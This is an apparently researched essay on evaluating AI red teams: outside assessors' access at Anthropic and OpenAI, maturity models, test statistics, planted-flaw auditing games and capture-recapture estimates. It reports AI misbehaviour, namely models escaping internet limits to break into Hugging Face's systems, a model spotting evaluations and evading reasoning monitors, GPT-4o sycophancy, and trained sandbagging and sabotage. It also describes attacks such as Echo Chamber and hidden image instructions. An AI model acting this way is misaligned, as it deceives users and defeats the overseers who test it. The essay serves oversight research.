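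The second trial followed a serious incident in which OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

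Anthropic and OpenAI have since made larger agreements. Under Anthropic's terms, announced in October, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
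|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What assessors can see | Internal tools, and information from staff, who have encouragement to share it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What they can publish | Their assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limitations | A report on released models only |
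| What the company can redact | Information in narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

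Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the task closest to grading a red team. Its staff will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff, and it decides which requests for further access to grant. This gives OpenAI some control over what the assessors see, much as software contractors once chose which projects to show evaluators. But Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what the assessors couldn't examine.

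Under one of OpenAI's other two agreements, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Under the other, Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well improve safety, but a customer shouldn't count it as an independent check.

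OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have narrow scopes and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic made the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

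Von Arx's complaint about Slack matters because people write Slack messages to get work done, usually without an assessor in mind. Suppose the retailer's policy requires a red team to approve every release. The approval form for the June release may be complete, while the messages show that engineers released the chatbot on Monday and asked for the form on Thursday. An assessor who sees only the form would conclude that the policy works. Reading private messages intrudes on employees' privacy, though, and staff may write less freely if they know outsiders are reading.

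### How much outsiders can verify

Even an assessor who can see everything may not be able to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators reported their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The work began in August, before Anthropic's October announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, not just the narrow categories in that announcement.

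METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. A reader can see how much work they did but can't check most of the reasoning that led from the evidence to the conclusions. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic said that it had removed information from METR's report that could help other AI developers move faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, the company declined to provide the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter dated December 4, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic's reason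 for the redactions is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But readers have to rely on METR's competence and independence.

Gyges (2026), writing in September before Anthropic announced the detailed terms of its arrangement with METR, objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks that if the rules for financial auditors applied, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

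However, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and METR took no payment for its work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR has also published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, such as the one about the early warning threshold. Its close ties to Anthropic don't seem to have prevented criticism in that case, though outsiders can't know what METR might have written without them.

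Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, unlike bank examiners, whom a bank can't send away. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors report at least quarterly and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body. Transluce's agreement includes part of this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full, unredacted report and be able to check the evidence, though the public still won't be able to.

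### Whether employees will speak candidly

CMMI appraisals require interviews, which are one of the best ways to find out whether people follow an official process. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. OpenAI is more restrictive. Apollo's assessors may talk to employees on a pre-approved list, but if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

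This rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it reverses the role of interviews in a CMMI appraisal, where appraisers use employees' answers to check the company's documents. At OpenAI, an employee's answer may need the company's confirmation before it can become public. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team routinely ignores a certain safety alert, and the alert system doesn't record who looked at what. Apollo can't report her statement unless OpenAI agrees that it is true.

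Employees also have to believe talking is safe. Suppose an AI company dismisses a safety researcher shortly before assessors arrive. The company says she broke its rules on confidential information, while she says she was only warning an outside evaluator about a risk.

Outsiders couldn't tell which account was right without knowing what information she shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to protect secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to help an assessor. But whoever was right, an engineer who heard about the dismissal might decide to tell assessors only what is already in the documents.

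A list of employees approved to talk to assessors gives them clear permission that they might otherwise lack. But if the company writes the list, it can leave out the people most likely to be critical, and those left off may take that as a warning. Assessors could avoid much of this by choosing interviewees themselves, at random from everyone who works on a system, just as CMMI now draws its sample of projects by computer. The company would then have to give everyone permission to answer, and an employee who spoke to an assessor would not stand out for having volunteered.

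## Whether software maturity levels carry over to testing AI models

An assessor with full access and candid interviewees still needs a list of practices to look for, and several are available. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* counts five maturity models for AI released by standards bodies, training organizations and universities between August 2025 and June 2026.

### What the models cover

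Most of these models rate how a company manages or secures AI in general. The most ambitious is CMMI AIM (Artificial Intelligence Maturity), which CMMI Institute launched in June 2026. It adds AI-specific guidance to 126 of CMMI's 276 practices, according to CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026), and appraisers use the usual CMMI method with some changes for AI. OWASP had already adapted its software security model, SAMM, into an AI Maturity Assessment in August 2025. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* describes three levels, from ad hoc awareness to fully integrated processes.

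*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turns the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary practices recommended by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into a questionnaire of 60 statements. *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), from SANS Institute, which trains security staff, offers a ten-minute self-assessment. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* (2026) rates a company's whole AI security program and explicitly excludes whether any particular AI project is secure.

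Two other maturity models cover red teams themselves. *Continuous Red Teaming*, a chapter of an online handbook, has four levels for AI red teams. *Know Thyself*, from FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, presents a five-level model developed at the health insurer Humana. That model is for teams that attack their own company's computer systems and doesn't cover AI.

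| Model | What it covers on adversarial testing | What raises the level |
|---|---|---|
| CMMI AIM | Testing and threats in general; the public summaries don't mention red teaming | Practices in use, with some analysis of performance |
| Dotan and colleagues | Whether the company evaluates and documents security issues | Broader, more robust work with more diverse input |
| OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment | Testing, as part of one domain | More integrated processes |
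| SANS Institute | One question in 15 | More thorough and automated testing |
| Cloud Security Alliance | No separate category among its 12 | Meeting objectives typical of each level |
| *Continuous Red Teaming* | The whole ladder | More systematic and automated testing |
| FS-ISAC | The whole ladder, for computer security | Progress on 27 subjects, seven of them relationships with other departments |

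Among general maturity models, the SANS model has the most explicit steps for red teaming. A company is at stage 2 if its ordinary penetration tests include AI systems but don't examine them deeply. To reach stage 3, it must imitate attackers in a basic way and map its defenses to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI. Stage 4 requires a dedicated AI red team, automated attacks during software development, and coverage of ATLAS from the first step of an attack to the last. At stage 5, the company tests continuously and detects new techniques automatically.

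These stages describe increasing effort, which probably helps. But the retailer could go from stage 2 to stage 4 without finding any flaw it would otherwise have missed. Red teaming also has very little effect on the overall rating. If all 15 questions had equal weight, going from 0 to 5 on the red teaming question would raise the company's average by a third of a stage.

### How little the results count

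Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that their model is "strongly process-oriented" and doesn't rate companies on how well they reduce risk. One of their reasons is that concepts such as fairness depend on context, so companies should be free to decide how to measure them. This is a weaker reason to ignore results when grading red teaming, because almost anyone would agree that a chatbot has failed if it sends a thief a refund.

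Their evaluators rate three things as low, medium or high: how many of the recommended activities the company covers, how robust the work is (for example, whether trained people do it regularly), and whether it draws on a wide range of people. Three highs earn the top score of 5, while two highs and a low earn a 3. The statement closest to a result is that the company documents how effective its measurements are, and a company could satisfy it even by documenting that its tests were ineffective.

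Dotan and colleagues applied the scoring to public documents from two companies, only as an illustration. They rated OpenAI low for coverage based on a 1,200-word statement from 2023, and Duolingo high based on 18 pages of standards for its English test. Detailed standards are some evidence of careful work, but an evaluator who relied on such documents would mainly learn which company had written more about its process.

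*Continuous Red Teaming* focuses more on results. It recommends that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed, that engineers fix critical flaws within seven days, and that monitoring catch over 90% of simulated attacks. A customer would want to know whether a program meets these targets. However, the chapter gives no source for its claim that fixes take 15 to 20 days on average at level 1 and under three days at level 3. These figures look a lot like the invented data in its sample program, where fixes take 14 and 18 days at level 1, and one and two days at level 3.

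The sample program also shows how a measure of results can mislead. It calculates a success rate by dividing the number of flaws found by the number of attacks tried. In the invented data, testers find two flaws in version 1 of a model with 500 attacks, and two in version 2 with 5,000. The rate falls from 0.4% to 0.04%, which makes version 2 look ten times safer, but it fell because an automated tool ran more attacks.

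### What "validated" means

CMMI Institute piloted AIM at three organizations: IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation. According to ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026*, the pilot helped validate that appraisers can apply AIM "reliably and consistently". ISACA, which owns CMMI Institute, gives no figures for how often appraisers agreed. IBM also sponsored the group that wrote the material, and Infosys contributed to it. CMMI Institute's product page, *CMMI AIM*, calls the model "already a proven success" and cites praise from the three participants.

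GTSC gives the fullest account of what changed, in ISACA's *How CMMI AI Maturity Shaped GTSC's AI Strategy*. The company appointed a chief AI officer, issued its first company-wide AI security policy and began training staff. It also reports that one group used AI to finish work in about a month that it had expected to take three or four. These may be real improvements, but they concern management and speed. GTSC is now setting up measures that include training completion and the number of documented AI processes in each department, but neither would show whether its AI systems resist attack.

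The Software Engineering Institute, where CMMI began, released its own AI maturity model with the consulting firm Accenture in June 2026. Its developers interviewed more than two dozen executives, surveyed nearly 600 practitioners and ran pilots at several large companies, according to *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework*. They also reviewed more than 100 existing AI maturity efforts and found that one of the main gaps was a lack of measurable criteria. This is much more preparation than most models get. It can show that practitioners find the questions sensible, but none of the pilots compared companies' levels with their later failures.

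Dotan and colleagues left validation to future work and expected "vast variations" in how evaluators would apply their guidelines. They consider some subjectivity useful because it prompts evaluators to explain their reasoning. Accepting that subjectivity is reasonable for a company trying to improve. GTSC similarly advises others to treat the findings as "risk ratings, not grades". But a customer choosing between two suppliers wants a grade, and will be misled if one supplier scored higher only because its evaluator was more generous.

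### A method that a ladder could use

Designers of a better maturity model could draw on OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October. It sets out an eight-phase method for testing AI systems, from planning to repair. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft in July. In that draft, testers first work out how the system is built and where an attacker could reach it. They then attack it, check whether the damage lasts beyond a single chat, and estimate how far it could spread.

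The last phase would be especially useful to an assessor. For each successful attack, the team writes a rule to detect it and adds the attack to the automatic tests run on later versions. An assessor could pick a serious flaw from the retailer's records, ask to see the detection rule, and check whether the test ran before the latest release. Such evidence would be harder to fake than a policy that requires the tests. It still wouldn't show whether the team had missed a worse flaw, and the manual is too new for anyone to know whether teams that follow it find more flaws.

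### A clean test still leaves room for failures

Even a better list of practices has to account for AI models giving different responses to the same request. When a programmer fixes a bug in ordinary software, she can usually rerun the test that exposed it and expect later runs to give the same result. But a chatbot may refuse a request 99 times and grant it on the hundredth, so testers can only estimate how often each kind of failure occurs.

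Suppose the retailer runs 10,000 trial conversations, randomly sampled to represent those customers will have, and the chatbot never pays an improper refund. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*) to the power of 10,000. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. A higher failure rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound.

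The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 improper refunds in a million conversations. When no trial fails, the upper bound on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To lower it to one in a million, the retailer would need about three million trials without a failure.

The bound also assumes that the check on the replies catches every failure. Companies often use another AI model to check replies, and it makes mistakes. If it misses one failure in five, the bound rises to 375 improper refunds in a million conversations. NeuralTrust lists recall, the share of real failures that a check catches, among the measures in the OWASP manual.

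Retests have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time, and engineers add a safeguard that does nothing. If the testers repeat the attack ten times, there is an 11% chance that it will fail every time and they will record the flaw as fixed. They would need 14 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Two companies could truthfully claim to retest every fix even if one tries each attack once and the other a hundred times.

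CMMI's level 4 uses numerical objectives and statistics, which suit testing a chatbot better than a list of pass-or-fail tests does. But the statistics are reliable only if the sample is representative, and red teams don't sample at random.

### Why attacks are not a random sample

A red team chooses attacks it expects to work, so the model may fail far more often in the team's trials than with ordinary customers, who mostly ask about deliveries. It may also fail far less often than it would against a determined thief who knows a trick the team hasn't thought of. The 95% bound applies only to conversations drawn in the same way as the trials, so 10,000 unsuccessful attacks put no upper bound on how often a new kind of attack would succeed.

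The trials may also not be independent. If the team writes 100 attacks and a script rewords each one 100 times, the test has 10,000 prompts. But if all the versions of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, those prompts provide little more information than 100 independent trials. The bound is then about 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000, even for attacks like those the team wrote.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, add that the attack success rate can change between sessions, so an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They recommend repeating the whole test several times to get a rough benchmark. They also warn against comparing different applications by this rate, because a banking chatbot tested with prompts unrelated to banking may get a misleading score. To compare success rates of 2% and 4% for two companies,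 a customer would need to know which attacks each company had tried.

### Attackers change what they try

An attacker can learn from failure. If the retailer's chatbot refuses him a refund, he can try a different story. He can also automate his attempts. If each attempt independently has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, he has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Ordinary software has adaptive attackers too, so this is partly a difference of degree. But fixing a hole in ordinary code often stops every attack that used it, while blocking one wording of a request to a chatbot may leave many others that work. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which tricks such as invisible characters and lookalike letters got past some widely used AI safeguards up to 100% of the time.

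This is a problem for levels that reward coverage of known techniques, as the SANS stages do. Suppose the retailer tests every technique in a public catalog in June and blocks them all. If researchers publish a new technique by October, the retailer's coverage of the June catalog will still be complete. NeuralTrust, for example, has published a technique called Echo Chamber, in which an attacker gets a model to keep referring to its own earlier replies until its safeguards weaken. A good team would try such a technique soon after it appeared. An assessor could check this by comparing when new attacks were published with when the team first tested them.

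### A level can outlast the model

A CMMI rating is valid for up to three years. A retailer that changes its AI model every four months will use nine models in that time. The rating describes the company's habits, and good habits can carry over from one model to the next, but tests that suited the first model may be inadequate for the ninth.

Suppose the retailer earned its rating when its chatbot could only answer questions. The next model can read images, and the one after that can issue refunds. If the team keeps running the original tests, however carefully, it will never try hiding an instruction in a photograph of a receipt. The process is still under control in Humphrey's terms, but it no longer covers the main risk.

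OWASP's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) describes a similar problem with software that AI helps to write. If a company starts producing ten times as much code, its earlier maturity level may no longer reflect how well it secures that code. The SAMM team calls this "maturity inflation" and recommends a new assessment.

Frequent appraisals would be expensive, so Cycode suggests updating the evidence continuously but scoring the program only once a year. Cycode sells software that collects such evidence, but the suggestion is good. For red teaming, a customer would want to know which version of the model the team last tested and what has changed since. Without that information, even an accurate rating of the company could be irrelevant to the product.

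### Models that recognize a test

Testers usually assume that a system will behave the same way in a test as in real use. Ordinary software can behave differently if someone programs it to. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. An AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document about the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Signs that a model recognizes a test make a good result less reassuring, though they don't prove that the model behaves better because it recognizes the test.

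Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests and in real use, it misbehaves 1% of the time. The testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more tests of the same kind will only make that wrong estimate more precise.

Whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test matters most for misconduct that the model might conceal, such as cheating on a task. It probably matters less when an attacker tricks the retailer's chatbot into paying a refund, because a realistic test and a real theft could contain the same words. None of the SANS stages mention this problem, so a company could reach stage 5 without checking for it.

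### When testers notice something and the release goes ahead

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

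The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although they hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions, despite the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

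OpenAI failed here at both finding and acting on problems. It had no test that could have measured the problem, and it went ahead despite a warning from experienced testers. A better test might have made the warning harder to dismiss, but the testers noticed something was wrong without one.

A rating based on activities could easily miss the second failure. Expert testers examined the update before release and reported their concerns, so an assessor who checked only for those two steps would have given OpenAI credit for both. To find the failure, the assessor would also have had to ask what happened to the concerns.

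In fairness to OpenAI, testers probably have vague worries about many updates, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. Companies rarely publish accounts of worries that proved unfounded, so it is hard to judge how seriously OpenAI should have taken this one at the time. OpenAI later said it would treat problems of model behavior as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

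Majumdar and colleagues note that red teaming began as part of deciding whether a project should go ahead. A red team that can only write reports has lost that role. The retailer's policy might say the team can delay a launch, but it is untested until someone uses it when a delay would be costly.

### Which practices carry over

Some experts think these differences don't justify a separate approach to AI. In *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argues that AI red teaming belongs within established software testing and evaluation, which has more than four decades of experience behind it. The tools differ, but the agency thinks the strategy and operations should be the same.

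Sinha and colleagues agree, noting that security red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Attackers exploit whichever weakness is easiest, whether in the AI model or the surrounding software. Flaws that nobody can fully repair aren't new either. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so the industry blocks specific attacks where it can and adds layers of protection that make the rest harder.

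They also describe the opposing view, that AI differs so much from ordinary software that applying security practice to it would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly. Its supporters want separate centers for reporting AI flaws and separate rules for rewarding people who find them.

The case for carrying over software practices is strongest for handling flaws after testers find them. Someone has to judge how serious a flaw is, assign it to an engineer, check the repair and decide whether to delay the release. These tasks depend mainly on the company and will still be necessary when it replaces the model. Many companies may also lack basic practices for handling failures. Dotan and colleagues cite an analysis of large companies' public disclosures in which 76% reported some commitment to AI ethics in 2022, such as a statement of principles or specialist staff, but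 only 2% reported keeping a log of AI incidents. Some may have kept a log without disclosing it, but a company without one will struggle to learn from its failures.

Even these practices need changes. A retest has to include enough attempts to detect a failure that happens only sometimes. Sinha and colleagues also recommend treating an unfixable weakness as a class, with each attack as a case within it. If engineers block one hidden instruction in a receipt, they can close that case while the class of hidden instructions stays open.

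Maturity levels carry over less well to the search for new flaws. An assessor with a background in ordinary software could follow ten serious findings through the retailer's records and see whether engineers dealt with them. But she would need to know how people currently attack AI models to judge whether the team had looked in the right places, and that knowledge goes out of date about as fast as the models do.

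## Measuring a red team by what it finds and misses

Records don't easily show whether a red team looked in the right places, so an assessor could test the team by hiding a flaw in a model and seeing whether the team finds it, or by hiring a second team and comparing the findings. She could also look at what went wrong after release. People who favor this approach think nobody should rely on a red team's report without some measure of how much the team misses.

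### What a clean report is worth

Their best argument is that if the retailer's testers find no serious failure in the chatbot, the report looks the same whether the chatbot is safe or the testers are poor. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the value of a clean result depends on how often the team's methods would produce a failure in an unsafe model, compared with a safe one.

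Suppose a team reports a serious failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, and a buyer thinks a chatbot is as likely to be unsafe as safe. After a clean report, the chance that it is unsafe drops from 50% to 10%. But if the team also reports serious failures in 85% of safe models, perhaps because it counts every rude reply, a clean report lowers the chance only to 40%. If the team reports failures in 90% of safe models too, the chance stays at 50% after a clean report. For this reason, Kaur considers the attack success rate the wrong way to judge a procedure.

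Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raises the question "Did our audit catch everything?" about the company's pre-release checks, and proposes answering it by giving auditors models with known problems. CSET suggests a simpler comparison, in which testers also attack a version of the model without its safeguards. This is meant to show how much the safeguards help, but it could also expose a weak team, since competent testers should find many problems in the unprotected version.

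These measures leave out some useful work. A red team that persuaded the retailer not to let its chatbot issue refunds might prevent more theft than one that found 20 ways to steal them, but it would have no findings to count. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question whole projects, so they could fairly object to a grade based only on flaws.

### Planted flaws

An assessor knows which flaws she planted, so she can count the ones the red team misses, which she can't do in an ordinary exercise. She can also guess how many real flaws the team missed. If it finds 7 of 10 planted flaws and 21 real ones, it may have found about 70% of the real ones too. There would then be about 30 real flaws, of which the team missed about nine.

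AI researchers call a blind test of this kind an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then had human teams investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal.

Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents. A single agent won 13% of the time, and combining many agents' findings raised the win rate to 42%. Tools for searching the training data and for inspecting the model's internal workings were key to winning. A team's score therefore depends partly on how much access the company gives it, so a poor score may be the company's fault.

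In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game, led by the UK AI Security Institute. They trained two of five models to hide some of their abilities. The other three were harmless, although two of them had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. After 160 working hours, the testers had classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and were confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was hiding abilities. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin flips would get on average.

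Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and five models are too few to estimate a success rate. But including harmless models made the test much more informative. A team that flags everything will catch every planted flaw, and the assessor will notice the false alarms only if some of the models have no planted flaws.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They had trained three of five models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide the sabotage. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and scores pointed to only one of the three. It had flagged evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence got lost when it summarized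 about 2,100 conversations. An assessor who gave the company credit for running an automated audit would have missed this weakness.

The testers in one game got one model right in 160 hours, and the researcher in the other got all five right in two hours. His models didn't conceal anything, so this doesn't show that he was better at the job. Scores on planted flaws are comparable only if the flaws are about equally hard to find.

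*AuditBench* is meant to be a common test. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and the models rarely admit to them. An AI agent investigates each model repeatedly and makes ten guesses at the behavior each time. The guesses included the right one in 35.5% of investigations when the agent had only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when it also had the best tool.

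Even within this benchmark, the agent's average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. The two types had the same 14 behaviors, but Sheshadri and colleagues used different training methods to plant and conceal them. A company that tested its red team on flaws it had planted itself could more than double the team's score by choosing the method that made them easier to find.

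### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The estimate of nine missed flaws assumed that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If the team is only half as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, its 21 findings are 35% of the real flaws. That means there are 60 real flaws, and the team has missed 39 of them.

A red team's score on planted flaws may overstate or understate its ability to find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviors may be easier to find, because narrow extra training changes a small part of the model, while a natural problem may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues point out that the flaws they planted may be harder to find than accidental ones, because people designed them to fool the testers. Both could be right about their own models, so an assessor probably can't apply one correction to every score.

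She could also reuse old flaws instead of planting new ones. If the retailer discovered a serious failure last year and never published it, she could restore the old version of the chatbot and give it to testers who don't know what was wrong. This would work only for failures that somebody eventually noticed, but it would still improve on planted flaws, which are limited to what the planter can imagine. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update, and someone choosing flaws to plant at the time might not have thought of it either.

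The number of planted flaws also matters. Anthropic reports that an AI agent built for red teaming found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. If those ten were a random sample of a larger class, the agent's success rate on that class could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Planting more flaws would narrow the range, but each test of human testers needs new flaws because they can't be retested on ones they already know.

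Testers may also search harder when they know someone has planted a flaw. The fairest test would be to plant one in an ordinary version of the chatbot without warning the team, and have someone else make sure the flaw is gone before release.

### Overlap between independent teams

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed flaws without planting any. Biologists developed it to count animals, such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. If few do, the lake must contain many fish that they didn't catch the first time.

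Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in the retailer's chatbot, and another finds 30, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there are 100 in total (40 × 30 / 12). Together the teams found 58 different flaws, so they missed about 42. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small numbers, gives a total of 97.

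The assessor needs only two lists for this calculation, but it assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. The next table shows how a chatbot with 200 flaws, most of them hard to find, could produce the same result.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the chatbot | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| First team finds | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Second team finds | 20 | 10 | 30 |
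| Both teams find | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The assessor sees only the right-hand column without its first row, so she again estimates that there are 100 flaws in total and that the teams missed 42 of them. They missed 142. Both teams tend to find the easy flaws, so their findings overlap, and she mistakes that overlap for a sign that few flaws remain.

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues had 25 auditors look for 33 flaws planted in research projects. Sixteen of the flaws were not even partially identified by any auditor. At least three auditors had a chance to find each flaw, and on average an auditor recognized about a quarter of the flaws in the projects she reviewed. If all the flaws had been equally hard to find, only about eight would have escaped everyone. Automated tools can also all miss the same flaws.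 *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that 27 of 194 known exposed passwords and other credentials in web applications escaped all nine scanners.

Similar teams make the estimate too low. If both teams run the same program and find the same 40 flaws, the formula gives 40 × 40 / 40 = 40, as if they had missed nothing. A company that wanted a flattering result could hire two teams with the same tools and training. The estimate comes out too high when the teams divide the work. If one tests mostly text and the other mostly images, they might share only three findings, and the estimate would rise to 400.

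This will become more important as AI models do more of the testing. As *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) explains, a second reviewer is useful only to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. Suppose two teams each miss 40% of flaws. If they work independently, the second will catch 60% of what the first missed. But if both rely on the same AI model and 36% of all flaws escape both teams, the second will catch only 10% of what the first missed.

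The assessor must also decide whether two findings are the same flaw. One team might hide an instruction in a photograph of a receipt, and the other in a warranty document. If she counts three such pairs as matches, the overlap rises from 12 to 15 and the estimated number of missed flaws falls from 42 to 25.

Software engineers have dealt with these problems since researchers introduced capture-recapture to software inspections in 1992. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, found that inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so its estimates are too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested the method on real inspection data and found no version accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. A broader study published in 2000, *A comprehensive evaluation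 of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content*, recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Two red teams are therefore probably too few, but each team has several members, and the individual testers' lists of findings might be more useful.

The method can work well under the right conditions. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used it to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from every log. In an experiment with real interruptions to the logging, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that passed integrity checks. But in a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of certain hard-to-see actions, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The intervals were barely wider, so someone who saw only the estimate would not have known it was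 unreliable. An assessor of red teaming would similarly have to look at how the teams worked before trusting the number.

### Failures that escape

An assessor could count escaped failures, which are serious failures that outsiders discover after release. A red team is supposed to prevent these, so counting them avoids the question of whether planted flaws are realistic. To compare products with different numbers of users, the assessor could report escaped failures per million conversations.

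This rate can still mislead. Suppose two companies release chatbots with the same 20 serious flaws. Each flaw appears about once in a million conversations, and someone reports it the first time it appears. The smaller company has one million conversations in a year, and its users discover about 13 flaws. The larger company has ten million, and its users discover all 20.

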